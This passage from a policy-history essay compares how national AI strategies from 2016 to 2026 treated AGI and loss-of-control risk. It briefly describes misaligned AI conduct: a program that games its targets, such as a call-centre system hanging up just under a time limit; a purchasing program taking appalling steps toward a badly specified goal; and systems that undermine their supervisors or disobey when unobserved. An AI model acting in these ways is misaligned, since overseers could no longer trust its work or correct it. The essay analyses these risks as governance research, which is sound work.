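Progress on the last two would make AI more useful but also harder to supervise. If a firm tells a purchasing program to cut costs and lets it choose the steps, the program may take one that appalls the firm, such as cancelling the contract for fire inspections. This is the problem of badly specified goals from Bostrom's argument, and paragraph 30 includes no research on it.

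The strategy warns, in the same paragraph that defines strong AI, that creating it may bring "negative consequences caused by the social and technological changes" that come with AI, as well as positive changes. This acknowledges a risk from AGI, but one that comes from changes in society rather than from people losing control of a machine. Mass unemployment would fit the description well, and perhaps a new kind of weapon would too. The strategy also rules out using AI to harm people intentionally and calls for minimizing the risk of negative consequences, but warns that too much regulation might slow development.

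Russia's government had to report to the president every year on the strategy's implementation and provide for it in draft federal budgets until 2030. But the indicators of success in research by 2024 were the numbers of articles and citations, registered results, and applied technologies in use, so an official could report progress on all of them without mentioning AGI.

Paragraph 57 comes closest to a precaution. It requires research to predict how AI technologies will develop and to forecast the social and ethical aspects of their use, and it requires decision-makers to take the results into account. The strategy defines "AI technologies" to include "prospective" techniques, among them techniques for developing AGI, so by its wording the forecasts should have covered AGI. However, the paragraph does not assign this work to any particular body, so it falls just short of counting as a measure.

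The strategy also provides for revision every three years to reflect developments in AI. A government that makes AGI a goal has particular reason to do this, because the sentence about negative consequences will need much more detail if the research succeeds.

### Japan's principle of controllability

Japan drafted principles for AI developers, separate from the industrial strategy it adopted in March 2017. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, an early version for the G7, has eight principles. One is that developers should make sure AI does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties.

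An advisory conference of experts expanded the list to nine, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). The conference published the result as *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* on 28 July 2017, eight days after China released its plan. Tsuchiya (2018) told a United Nations forum that "international discussions" meant those at bodies such as the G7 and the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries. The draft was a proposal to other governments and was not binding in Japan.

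Controllability is one of the nine principles. The conference was concerned with AI systems that connect to networks, where control can fail even if no single system is very capable. For example, two delivery firms might use route-planning programs that respond to each other's vans. Each program could work as its owner intended, but together they could send every van down the same street, and neither firm could fix this by inspecting its own software.

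The controllability principle would matter even more for AGI, because developers who cannot stop a route planner will not be able to stop a more capable system. But someone could support the principle without believing AGI was possible, so its inclusion alone does not qualify Japan's draft for any of the six labels.

### India's categories of AI

In the 2018–19 budget speech, India's finance minister asked NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, to set up a national programme on AI. NITI Aayog published the resulting discussion paper, *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, in June 2018. Despite the title, it described the paper as groundwork for a strategy and deliberately left out costs and details of execution. It chose five areas in which AI might do the most social good: health care, agriculture, education, cities and transport.

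A technical primer near the beginning explains several categories of AI:

| Term | Meaning in the paper | Example or comment in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | Behaves intelligently but has no consciousness of what it is doing | A chatbot that does not know who it is |
| Strong AI | Thinks as a person does, with a conscious mind | Two people in conversation |
| Narrow AI | Does one task or a set number of tasks | The chess computer Deep Blue, which could not have played tic-tac-toe |
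| General AI | Does a wide range of tasks in many environments | Nobody has yet claimed to have built it |
| Superintelligence | General and strong AI that surpasses human intelligence | "if it ever does" |

NITI Aayog was right to separate the distinction between narrow and general AI, which concerns what a system can do, from the one between weak and strong AI, which concerns whether it has experiences. Many writers conflate the two. But NITI Aayog's definition of superintelligence also combines them, because it requires a system to be both general and strong. Taken literally, it would exclude a machine that outperformed people at everything but had no experiences. This makes it a poor definition for thinking about risk, since a program could empty a bank account or resist a shutdown without having experiences.

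The summary of NITI Aayog's paper treats ethics as a matter of fairness, accountability, transparency, privacy and security. The paper proposes ethics councils at the planned research centres, and these councils could in principle have considered longer-term risks. Its primer also praises deep neural networks, the layered learning programs behind most of the recent progress in AI, for giving AI "the ability to do the unexpected". The primer presents this unpredictability as an advantage over older software, whereas the American research plan of 2016 had treated it as a reason AI is hard to make safe.

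In the paper, NITI Aayog wrote that India was some distance from producing pioneering AI and should take advantage of being a latecomer by adapting technology from elsewhere. A government that expects to import AI is likely to worry more about whether it works for Indian farmers than about who might build AGI. But India would still be exposed to any catastrophe that AGI caused, even if it was developed abroad.

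### Canada, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

Canada usually gets the credit for the first national AI strategy, but it published no full strategy text in 2017. The government announced the programme in its March budget and gave CIFAR 125 million Canadian dollars to run it. The programme mainly aimed to attract and train researchers, with institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. The only documents to check for a Canadian position on AGI were the budget announcement and descriptions of the research programme.

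Some of Canada's AI leaders had already considered the subject. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had prominent roles in the institutes the programme supported, had both signed the 2015 open letter.

The United Arab Emirates announced its strategy and appointed a minister for AI in October 2017, and published a longer document later. Singapore started a national research programme in 2017 and published a full strategy in November 2019, centred on five projects in areas such as freight, schools and the treatment of chronic disease. South Korea published a strategy for industry, education and public services in December 2019.

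These documents differ too much for a simple count of which countries did not mention AGI. Singapore and South Korea each had a full text in which officials could have discussed it. Canada had only a budget announcement, and labeling it "no mention" would give it the same weight as a complete national plan. The tally below leaves out all four countries.

### What comparative studies could have detected

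Several researchers have compared national strategies, but their categories were too broad or too practical to reveal much about AGI. In Kung's review of 28 strategies, Russia's aim of creating AGI would fall under research, together with grants for doctoral students. A warning about superintelligence would probably fall under ethics, together with privacy. The totals for each area would not reveal either passage.

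Foffano and colleagues' study of investment plans in 15 EU strategies would miss any warning about AGI that came without money.

A 2025 study from Athens, which comes closer to the subject, found that the documents it examined did not address AGI. This is weak evidence about what governments wrote between 2016 and 2020, because most of the documents date from after the first wave and AGI was not among the ten keywords the study counted.

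Adding "AGI" to a list of keywords would be of limited help because the documents use different terms. The White House wrote "General AI". The European Parliament's resolution has no special term and refers to AI that could surpass human intellectual capacity. A search for "general artificial intelligence" would find the Chinese research topic in one English translation but not in DigiChina's. A search for "strong AI" would find NITI Aayog's explanation of consciousness, which is a different subject.

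A keyword count also cannot show whether a document treats AGI as a goal or a danger. The Russian strategy and the Beijing principles both name AGI, but the Russian strategy calls for scientists to create it, while the Beijing principles call for research on its risks. To detect attention to long-term risk, a researcher has to read each passage and record what it recommends. That takes longer, especially across a dozen languages, and involves judgments that other readers may dispute.

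### The documents on one scale

The table applies the six labels to the documents above and to the American, British and European documents from earlier sections. It leaves out the European Parliament's 2018 collection of essays because each contributor wrote in a personal capacity. "Definition only" also covers a bare statement that AI might surpass people, because no other label fits the European Parliament's resolution better.

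| Document | Standing | Labels | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House policy report, October 2016 | National government | Acknowledged as a risk; given a measure | Describes possible extinction; tells a subcommittee to monitor milestones |
| US research plan, October 2016 | National government | Research aim; acknowledged as a risk | Lists general-purpose AI as a research subject; asks for work on self-modifying systems |
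| US research plan, June 2019 | National government | Research aim; acknowledged as a risk | Makes general-purpose AI a long-term goal; repeats the 2016 safety paragraph |
| House of Commons committee report, October 2016 | Advice from a parliamentary committee | Acknowledged as a risk | Quotes the warning by Hawking and colleagues |
| House of Lords committee report, April 2018 | Advice from a parliamentary committee | Dismissed | Contrasts superintelligence with "far more mundane" real risks |
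| European Parliament draft on robotics, May 2016 | Draft | Acknowledged as a risk | Warns about control and the survival of the species |
| European Parliament resolution on robotics, February 2017 | Request to the Commission | Definition only | States that AI could surpass people, without calling this a danger |
| EU expert group's draft guidelines, December 2018 | Draft expert advice | Acknowledged as a risk | Explains how self-improving AGI could lose its alignment |
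| EU expert group's final guidelines, April 2019 | Expert advice | Acknowledged as a risk; dismissed | Reports both views in a footnote |
| State Council's development plan, July 2017 | National government | Research aim | Lists theories of general AI as a research topic |
| *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, May 2019 | Statement by institutes and companies | Acknowledged as a risk | Encourages research on risks from AGI and superintelligence |
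| Chinese expert committee's principles in DigiChina's translation, June 2019 | Official guidance from experts | Acknowledged as a risk | Refers to future risks from more advanced AI |
| Russian strategy in CSET's translation, October 2019 | National government | Research aim; acknowledged as a risk | Aims to create AGI; mentions "negative consequences" |
| NITI Aayog's discussion paper (primer and summary), June 2018 | Government discussion paper | Definition only | Defines general AI and superintelligence |
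| Japanese draft guidelines, July 2017 | Draft for international discussion | None | Controllability applies equally to narrow systems |

The labels add up as follows:

| Label | Documents |
|---|---|
| No mention | 0 |
| Definition only | 2 |
| Research aim | 4 |
| Dismissed | 2 |
| Acknowledged as a risk | 10 |
| Given a measure | 1 |

Some of these decisions were close. The White House report could also be labelled "dismissed", since it held that concern about superintelligence should have little effect on policy. It isn't labelled that way here because it also called for some attention to the possibility. A stricter reader would remove the Chinese expert committee's document from the ten that acknowledge a risk, and might remove the House of Commons committee's too.

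These fifteen documents include the ones most likely to discuss AGI and cover only a few of the countries in Kung's review. The zero for "no mention" therefore cannot be generalized to all governments, and ten out of fifteen is not an estimate of the share of governments that saw a risk.

The count of ten documents also overstates official concern, because only four, the three American documents and the Russian strategy, came from national governments. Two are European drafts, and the final texts cut their warnings or reduced them to a footnote. The other four are by parliamentarians, experts or research institutes.

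Three of the four documents that made general AI a research aim also acknowledged a risk from it. The exception is China's plan, unless its phrase "robot alienation" meant that robots might stop obeying.

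## Why governments planned for narrow applications

Officials rarely explain what they leave out of a plan. Most of the direct testimony about AGI comes from people involved in the American documents of 2016. For other countries, researchers have to infer the reasons from who wrote the strategies and what the writers wanted AI to do.

### The state of the technology

The simplest explanation is that AI was narrow in 2016 and most of the experts governments consulted expected it to stay narrow for decades. A government writing a plan with a five-year budget has little to say about a machine that nobody knows how to build. The National Science and Technology Council reported that leading researchers were optimistic about further rapid progress but saw "no clear path toward General AI".

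Ed Felten co-chaired the subcommittee that drafted the White House policy report. In January 2018, after leaving the White House, he called himself a "Singularity skeptic", like many computer scientists, in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on Princeton CITP's technology policy blog. The singularity is a popular name for the moment when an intelligence explosion changes human life beyond recognition.

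Felten gave his main reason in a second post for Princeton CITP, using chess as his example. Computing power had doubled about every 18 months for several decades, growing roughly ten-billion-fold. Over more than thirty years of that growth, the ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line. Each doubling of computing power added only a modest number of points, on a scale where a player rated 100 points higher should beat the opponent 64% of the time.

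Felten then asked what would follow if designing better machines were like playing better chess. Let *I* be a machine's intelligence, and suppose that its rate of improvement depends only on the logarithm of *I*:

d*I*/d*t* = *k* log *I*

Under this rule, a machine that went from 1,000 units of intelligence to 1,000,000 would improve only twice as fast. Its intelligence at time *T* would grow roughly like *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line, so no explosion would occur. Felten found such diminishing returns "very plausible" but accepted that nobody can know for sure. One reader, Paul Christiano, objected to Felten's claim that almost nothing grows faster than exponentially, noting that human population growth had sped up over history from about 0.001% a year to 1%.

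Felten's argument is probably close to the reasoning behind the footnote in which the White House doubted an intelligence explosion and suggested gradual growth instead. But the argument counts only against an explosion. Gradual progress can still take machines past human ability, as it did in chess, where programs improved at a steady rate and overtook every human player.

The state of the technology explains why no government wrote detailed rules for AGI, and probably why many ignored it. It does not explain why China, Russia and the United States, which had the same narrow systems, made general AI a research aim, since if AGI was too remote to plan for, it was also too remote to be a goal. Nor does it explain why Russia's strategy called for basic research to create AGI but none on how to control it.

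### Plans for growth

Governments mostly wanted their AI strategies to make their countries richer. Jason Furman expressed this most clearly at the New York workshop, where he worried about having too little AI. He said the previous decade had brought substantial innovation in robotics and AI, but raising productivity growth would take "a much faster pace of innovation".

The National Science and Technology Council quoted Furman in its case for more research funding. His remark was about productivity, so it is evidence of his priorities but not of any view about AGI. The council also cited estimates that research spending was only a quarter to a half of the level best for economic growth. Elsewhere in its report, it cited a study of 17 countries which found that robots had added about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth between 1993 and 2007. Economists can use figures like these to estimate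 the cost of a delay in AI, but nobody could produce a comparable estimate for loss of control.

Competition between countries added to the pressure. In *Talking AI into Being*, a close reading of official AI documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) found that all four governments made much the same argument: AI was coming whatever anyone did, other countries were racing to exploit it, the outcome was uncertain, and national leaders therefore had to act. The German government warned in its high-tech strategy that "the fast beat the slow". The US Department of Defense warned that failure to adopt AI would contribute to a decline in prosperity.

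This story includes plenty of fear, mostly of falling behind. A minister who has just called AI inevitable and vital to the nation will find it awkward to add that success might be dangerous. Bareis and Katzenbach also noticed that the story is inconsistent, since governments described AI as unstoppable and then promised to steer it. A government that believes it can steer AI has some reason to consider which developments to avoid.

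The study is limited as evidence about AGI. Its American documents date from 2018 onwards, so it leaves out the 2016 White House reports, which discussed superintelligence at more length than most. It also analyses rhetoric, which is an imperfect guide to what officials believed.

A purely economic explanation also fits the American case badly, because the subcommittee behind the policy report included the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, none of which exists to promote growth. But security officials had their own reasons to focus on nearer threats. In an interview that Futurism's *Obama* quotes, the president said he wanted his national security team to worry about hostile groups breaking into computer systems, which he regarded as an extension of ordinary cybersecurity.

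Unlike the state of the technology, competition can explain why a government that fears its rivals would want general AI first and would avoid anything that might slow its own researchers. This fits Russia's strategy, which aims to create AGI and warns against too much regulation, and it fits China's plan fairly well.

### Harms that already had victims

Officials also faced more urgent complaints. At the White House workshops, speakers often cited software that some American judges used in sentencing and bail decisions. ProPublica had published evidence that one such program produced racially biased scores. A defendant with an unfair score has a lawyer, a court and existing laws against discrimination, none of which are available to people whom a future machine might harm.

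At the second workshop, according to Conn, White House staff members Roy Austin and Lynn Overmann described their difficulties with biased programs in policing and criminal justice. Tom Dietterich, an AI researcher, compared police data with records from volunteer birdwatchers. Birdwatchers go where they expect birds, and police patrol where they expect criminals, so both sets of records are distorted. Dietterich said researchers could model and correct for this kind of bias unless it was extreme. Officials could act on that advice because it identified a cause and at least a partial remedy.

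Jobs attracted even more attention. Obama told the same interviewer that most people were worrying about whether a machine would replace them at work, not about the singularity. The National Science and Technology Council recommended a separate report on automation and the job market by the end of 2016, while the research plan set no deadline for its work on long-term safety.

The explanation is convincing about what officials did first but less so about why they stopped there, because work on present harms can lead to work on later ones. The council itself wrote that fairness and safety were technically related, since engineers working on either try to prevent unintended behaviour. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who worked on ethics for the AI company Lucid, told Conn that making today's automated decisions easier to understand would help make future systems clearer. A ministry that agreed could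 have extended its work on bias to more capable systems without starting a separate programme on AGI.

### Science fiction and the fear of ridicule

Many officials knew of superintelligence through films. In the House of Commons, Graham Stringer asked experts the "Terminator" question, and the White House report mentioned science fiction in its paragraph on extinction. A minister who asked for money to prevent a robot takeover might reasonably have expected newspapers to mock the request.

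Officials also had trouble telling which specialists to believe. Rubin points out in *Beneficial Precaution* that outsiders can barely follow research in most technical fields. Policymakers therefore struggle when some experts say the singularity is imminent and others call it science fiction. Officials who cannot judge the arguments may choose the view that sounds respectable.

Jason Matheny, the IARPA director who co-led work on the 2016 research plan, complicates this explanation because he was plainly not too embarrassed to discuss the danger. In an interview that December, he named AI, biological and cyber technology as the three technologies that worried him most as potential threats, according to Eaves (2017).

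In March 2018, Matheny told a conference that he was "much less worried about 'Terminator' and Skynet scenarios" than about "digital 'Flubber' scenarios". Skynet is the computer system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and Flubber is a bouncing blob that causes accidental chaos in a film comedy. Nextgov's *This is Why the IARPA Director Doesn’t Worry About Self-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reported that he considered badly designed programs a bigger existential threat than a vengeful machine. His concern was close to Bostrom's argument about badly specified goals, but a reader who saw only the headline would have been reassured.

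Felten most likely believed what the White House report said. He defended his scepticism under his own name after he left the White House. Hibbard, an outsider, guessed that officials did not want to alarm the public, but they published the possibility of human extinction, which officials with that aim would probably have left out.

Fear of ridicule may have mattered more in other countries. It could explain why the European Parliament removed Delvaux's warning, but the Parliament may instead have wanted to keep a resolution about liability on topic.

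### Whether ministries had anything to adopt

Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody had set foot on the planet, he said, "so how can we productively worry about this problem now?" *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) quotes the remark as an example of preferring problems that people already understand. If Ng was right, even a ministry that took the danger of AGI seriously could do nothing useful about it.

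But researchers had suggested several steps governments could take. Bostrom had sent the White House four research topics, Cotton-Barratt had asked British MPs for research and durable rules, and others had proposed a standing commission. None of these proposals required predicting when AGI would arrive, and science agencies often fund work whose results nobody can foresee. Officials could clearly write such ideas into government documents, since the American task force took up similar ones within months.

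This explanation fits the British case even less well. A commission is among the easiest things for a government to create, yet British ministers created other new bodies for AI instead.

A weaker version of the explanation is more plausible. Most of the proposals were for research, and a ministry of industry cannot easily promise a scientific result by the end of a five-year plan. Ministries are better at passing laws, issuing licences and sending inspectors. Soares had advised against broad regulation, and Cotton-Barratt thought it too early for legislators to settle the long-term questions. Their caution probably made their requests more acceptable, but it also left ministries with few duties to assign. One exception was Hibbard's proposal for a worldwide search for powerful AI systems.

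Bostrom, Soares and Cotton-Barratt were also responding to American and British inquiries. Officials in other countries could read their proposals, but may never have received a submission they had to consider.

### Interested doubt and the charge of distraction

People focused on near-term AI and people focused on long-term AI suspected each other of misleading the public. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute called them "presentists" and "futurists" in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He also examined whether people might use scepticism about superintelligence as a political tool, with the tobacco industry as his model. From the 1950s, cigarette makers and their allies tried to prevent regulation by promoting the idea that the science on cancer was unsettled.

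He saw several reasons why the same could happen with AI. Large companies were developing it and might want to avoid regulation. The uncertainty would be hard to resolve, because nobody can safely test whether superintelligence is catastrophic. The experts best placed to judge the danger were also the people who might build the machines. He compared this to leaving the study of tobacco and cancer to the agronomists who grow the crop.

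University researchers had a different motive. British AI research had lost much of its funding after the Lighthill report of 1973, and interest in the field slumped again in the late 1980s. Researchers who remembered those years might play down superintelligence for fear that inflated hopes would lead to another collapse.

By 2018 he had found only hints that any of this was happening. Sceptics were not paying for advertising campaigns, and most of them argued politely in journals. Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had both expressed scepticism, but a survey of 45 AGI projects had found only two that dismissed the risks. He also recognised that a company might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible. A company's stated view of the risks therefore reveals little about its motives.

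Self-interested doubts about AI risk may have reached officials, but there is no good evidence that they changed any of the first strategies. The US Chamber of Commerce told the White House that fears of rogue AI came from a misunderstanding. But DeepMind's founders had helped to organise the 2015 conference on AI safety, and in the EU's expert group the fiercest reported opposition to the passage about the long term came from two academics.

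The opposite charge was that talk of extinction drew attention away from people AI was already harming. Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Talk of extinction could have this effect because ministers have limited time and research agencies have limited money.

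General AI does not seem to have crowded out other concerns in the White House report, which gives it about one page in forty and devotes a chapter to fairness, safety and governance. Conn reported that Crawford herself spoke at the first White House workshop about making opaque programs accountable. The criticism may have applied more to newspapers than to governments.

Even so, the charge may have influenced officials, whether or not it was true. It gave them a respectable reason to leave superintelligence out, and the House of Lords committee repeated a version of it in its chapter on public attitudes.

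### Near-term and long-term concerns

Some researchers thought it was a mistake to separate near-term from long-term concerns about AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that the two were connected in many ways. People worried about superhuman AI should care about present policy, because today's research, rules and partnerships could affect long-term outcomes. For example, a government that trained inspectors to examine recruitment software would have some of the staff it needed to examine more capable systems. People working on privacy or bias could also use the forecasts of those worried about superhuman AI.

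Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the labels "near-term" and "long-term" caused confusion because each combined answers to four separate questions:

| Dimension | The choice |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current systems, or much more advanced ones? |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society, or effects much further in the future? |
| Certainty | Issues that people understand fairly well, or speculative ones? |
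| Extremity | Harms of every size, or mainly very large ones? |

Each of these is a matter of degree, and the answers do not always match. Suppose a simple program wrongly accuses thousands of families of benefit fraud. The technology is current, but children whose families lose their homes may be affected for life. A strict division into near-term and long-term would put the case in both groups, and perhaps nobody would study the lasting harm.

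Prunkl and Whittlestone cited the White House policy report as an example of writing that treats "long-term" as a synonym for AGI. An official who thinks this way and puts AGI aside may also put aside the lasting effects of ordinary software and overlook systems that are well short of AGI but far more capable than those of 2016. Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted more work on this middle ground, including effects five to ten years away, a period that a national strategy could reasonably cover.

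The two labels also led people to misidentify what they disagreed about. Oren Etzioni responded to Bostrom with survey data showing that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being close. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's view, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important it was to work on the risk now and whether such work could achieve anything.

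The White House largely avoided Etzioni's mistake because its main argument did not depend on dates. The Lords committee came closer to making it by relying on the lack of progress towards AGI. Both papers on the division came out too late to influence most of the first strategies.

### Whether an AI strategy was the right place to look

Governments usually plan for disasters in documents other than AI strategies, so a strategy that omits AGI does not prove that nobody in government was thinking about it. Britain's National Risk Register covers emergencies such as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks. The 2017 edition looked five years ahead and the 2020 edition only two, and neither had an entry for AGI. A danger that experts placed decades away could not have qualified, however large. The register is the public version of a classified assessment, which also looked a few years ahead.

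The British government therefore considered AGI too distant for its risk register and too speculative for its industrial plans. At least one senior US intelligence official worried about advanced AI, but his agency, IARPA, also had other priorities. Eaves reported that its biggest recent increase in investment had gone to biosecurity.

### Which explanations fit

The state of the technology and the economic purpose of the strategies explain most of what governments wrote. AI was still narrow, so officials could write a plan about its uses in hospitals, farms and factories and feel that they had covered the subject. Governments were also competing for growth and prestige, so the few national governments that looked further ahead tended to treat general AI as something to build. This explanation also fits India, which expected to adapt technology from abroad and so had little reason to make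 AGI a goal or a concern.

Present harms explain what the ethics chapters included better than they explain why AGI was absent. This explanation fits the American and British inquiries, where witnesses could press their complaints in public. But China's plan also named employment and privacy among its main risks, so officials could reach a similar list in other ways.

Researchers had offered proposals that the United States and Britain could have adopted, though they may have offered none to countries that nobody lobbied. Fear of ridicule and commercial self-interest are plausible explanations for the narrow focus, but both remain conjecture. Evidence for either would have to come from drafts, minutes or the recollections of the people who made the cuts. The European Parliament's amendments are the closest thing to this, but the members who deleted the warning about human survival gave no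 reasons.

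## How official documents changed, 2021–2026

In 2017 the British government illustrated AI only with narrow tasks, such as translation. In 2021 it wrote that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. American officials used stronger language in 2023 but had dropped it by 2025. The European Union also addressed loss of control in a binding law, and a leading Chinese journal did so in an essay.

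### Britain's promise of 2021

The Office for Artificial Intelligence published the UK government's *National AI Strategy* in September 2021. The strategy includes a sentence about AGI, then immediately turns to nearer dangers, such as deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure, but it also mentions risks from "unsafe future versions of the technology itself".

The government promised that the Office for AI would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term safety and risks, including how much technical expertise the government had. It also promised to work with defence officials, security officials and leading researchers to learn how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". It wanted a "more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI", similar to what the White House had asked of its subcommittee in 2016.

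The strategy gets the label "given a measure" as well as "acknowledged as a risk" because its first promise gave a job to a particular office. But the job had no deadline, and officials could have done it by holding a few meetings. The passage takes up less than a page near the end of a plan to make Britain "an AI and science superpower".

It is unclear what prompted the sentence. ChatGPT appeared fourteen months later, so chatbots weren't the reason. The government credited its AI Council, a group of outside experts, with a key role in the strategy as a whole. Council members may have pressed for the sentence, or officials may have come to accept the requests that researchers had been making since 2016.

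### What happened to the American paragraph on long-term safety

The American research plans of 2016 and 2019 contained the same paragraph on software that rewrites itself. In May 2023 the Biden administration's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* replaced it with three sentences. The first refers to "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", whether through self-modifying AI or by other means. The old paragraph did not contain the word "existential".

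The second sentence adds two long-term risks. People might build AI so deeply into daily life that it causes large problems nobody can now predict. A system might also learn "specification gaming", meeting its numerical targets without doing the task. For example, a call-centre program that has to keep calls under four minutes could learn to hang up at three minutes fifty. According to the last sentence of the passage, these risks are difficult to quantify and need more research.

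The new passage is blunter than the old one but less useful to scientists. In 2016 the task force listed four kinds of research, including confinement and value learning, but none of them remain in the safety chapter. The closest replacement is a request for formal verification, or mathematical proof that a program behaves as it should, which the administration did not connect with AGI. Building general-purpose AI remained a goal of the plan, as in 2019.

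Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. In April, Trump's science office asked the public how to rewrite the 2023 plan so that the United States would be the "unrivaled world leader in AI", according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025). The AI Action Plan, a broader policy document, followed in July.

The Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says that the inner workings of the most advanced systems "are poorly understood". The administration's stated worry was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. *Viewpoint* (2025), a commentary in the industry magazine Insurance Journal, complained that the plan did not address AGI or superintelligence at all. Yet the plan told DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to start a programme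 on understanding AI systems, controlling them and protecting them from attack.

| | Research plans of 2016 and 2019 | Research plan of 2023 | Action Plan of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Software that rewrites itself may abandon its designers' goals | Existential risk from AGI; deep dependence on AI; specification gaming | Unpredictable systems are hard to use where lives are at stake |
| Research requested | Self-monitoring, confinement, value learning, and values that survive self-modification | "Additional research" | Interpretability, control and robustness |
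| Who should do it | No agency named | No agency named | DARPA, with the federal AI testing centre and the National Science Foundation |

The government had therefore stopped mentioning existential risk before it assigned research on control to any agency. This gives some support to the White House's 2016 argument that good policy would be nearly the same whether or not policymakers feared superintelligence. A general who wants a dependable drone and a researcher who fears AGI both need to know why a system does what it does. But the general may stop funding the research once the drone works, while the researcher also needs to know whether a system more capable than its testers would still obey when it could get away with disobeying.

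The Action Plan also returned to two parts of the 2016 monitoring scheme, without mentioning AGI. It called for intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, much as Recommendation 11 had asked the government to watch for milestones abroad. It also gave the subcommittee that was once supposed to watch for General AI a different task, recommending quality standards for the scientific data used in training.

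In September 2025 the White House told agencies to favour research on the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems", according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). It is unclear how much research followed. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommendations and found that by late August 2026 the administration had completed a public step on 7, partly carried out 54 and had 9 in progress. The paper could not verify the remaining 33. Its account of the plan's innovation chapter describes tests of several Chinese models but does not mention the DARPA programme.

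The Action Plan had promised a new research plan. According to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026), the science office had yet to deliver an AI plan in August 2026. This was presumably the same plan.

### Britain after Bletchley

The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 was the turning point for governments as a group. Representatives of 28 countries signed a declaration that called it especially urgent to better understand the risks of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase the House of Lords Library quoted in a briefing for peers. Governments had rarely written about loss of control before the summit, but those that did so afterwards could cite a text that their allies and rivals had also signed.

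Britain used the summit to launch an AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced systems and studies how to keep them under control. This was a far larger measure than the coordination the government had promised in 2021. In 2025 the Labour government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, to reflect its focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". The institute kept its work on control and alignment, so the new name is weak evidence of a retreat. Britain also declined to sign the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025, but that text was mainly about inclusion and sustainability.

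Legislation moved more slowly. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. By December 2025 the government had not published a bill, and technology secretary Liz Kendall told MPs she was considering action in specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing bill".

British officials also spoke more openly about loss of control. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, raised "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that might escape human oversight. He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but that it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. The government had also commissioned a study of loss-of-control emergencies from the research organisation RAND, which recommended that governments and developers agree on what counts as loss of control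 and how to detect it. The National Risk Registers of 2017 and 2020 had no entry for AGI, so this was a considerable change in what officials were willing to prepare for.

On 17 December 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave the government's answer to a written question about superintelligence. She wrote that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence, but that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously". She named loss of control among the risks the institute was studying. Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records, includes her answer on its page *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

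Lloyd's statement is slightly weaker than the 2021 sentence. The earlier government took the *risk* from non-aligned AGI seriously, while Lloyd asked people to take seriously the *possibility* that someone would build it. But unlike ministers in 2021, she could point to an institute already working on the problem.

### The House of Lords in 2026

In 2018 a Lords committee called the real risks of AI "far more mundane" than superintelligence. On 8 January 2026 peers debated whether advanced AI would stay controllable, and nearly everyone who spoke treated this as a serious question, according to the record on Parallel Parliament (2026).

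Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the debate by asking the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatened humanity with extinction, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the 2018 committee, asked for "binding legislation with clear mandates" before AGI or superintelligence arrived. He also complained that the institute's new name confused safety with security. His speech is the best single comparison across the eight years because he had endorsed the earlier judgment.

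The debate as a whole is harder to compare with the 2018 report, because a committee hears witnesses and has to agree on a text, whereas peers who join a short debate have usually chosen the subject because it worries them. Even so, Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green peer, thought there was a great deal of hype about AGI and was more worried that services relying on AI would fail in a power cut.

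The peers also had better explanations available than the committee had given its readers. The House of Lords Library's briefing described two ways of losing control. In the passive kind, people stop supervising properly, perhaps because decisions come too fast or because they trust the machine too much. For example, a benefits officer who has to approve 2,000 automated decisions a day cannot properly check them. In the active kind, the system undermines its supervisors, either because somebody designed it to or because its goals differ from theirs. The Library gave badly specified goals as one cause of this, an argument that Soares had put to the White House in 2016 and the Lords committee had left out.

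Baroness Harding of Winscombe revived another proposal from 2016, for an inquiry like Mary Warnock's on embryology. Harding said that Warnock's 14-day limit on human embryo research had lasted forty years, and that scientists at the time could keep embryos alive for only a couple of days. The example suits AGI well because Warnock set the limit before anyone could reach it. Harding also argued that the AI Security Institute studies what models do, and that ethicists and social scientists should help decide what models ought to do.

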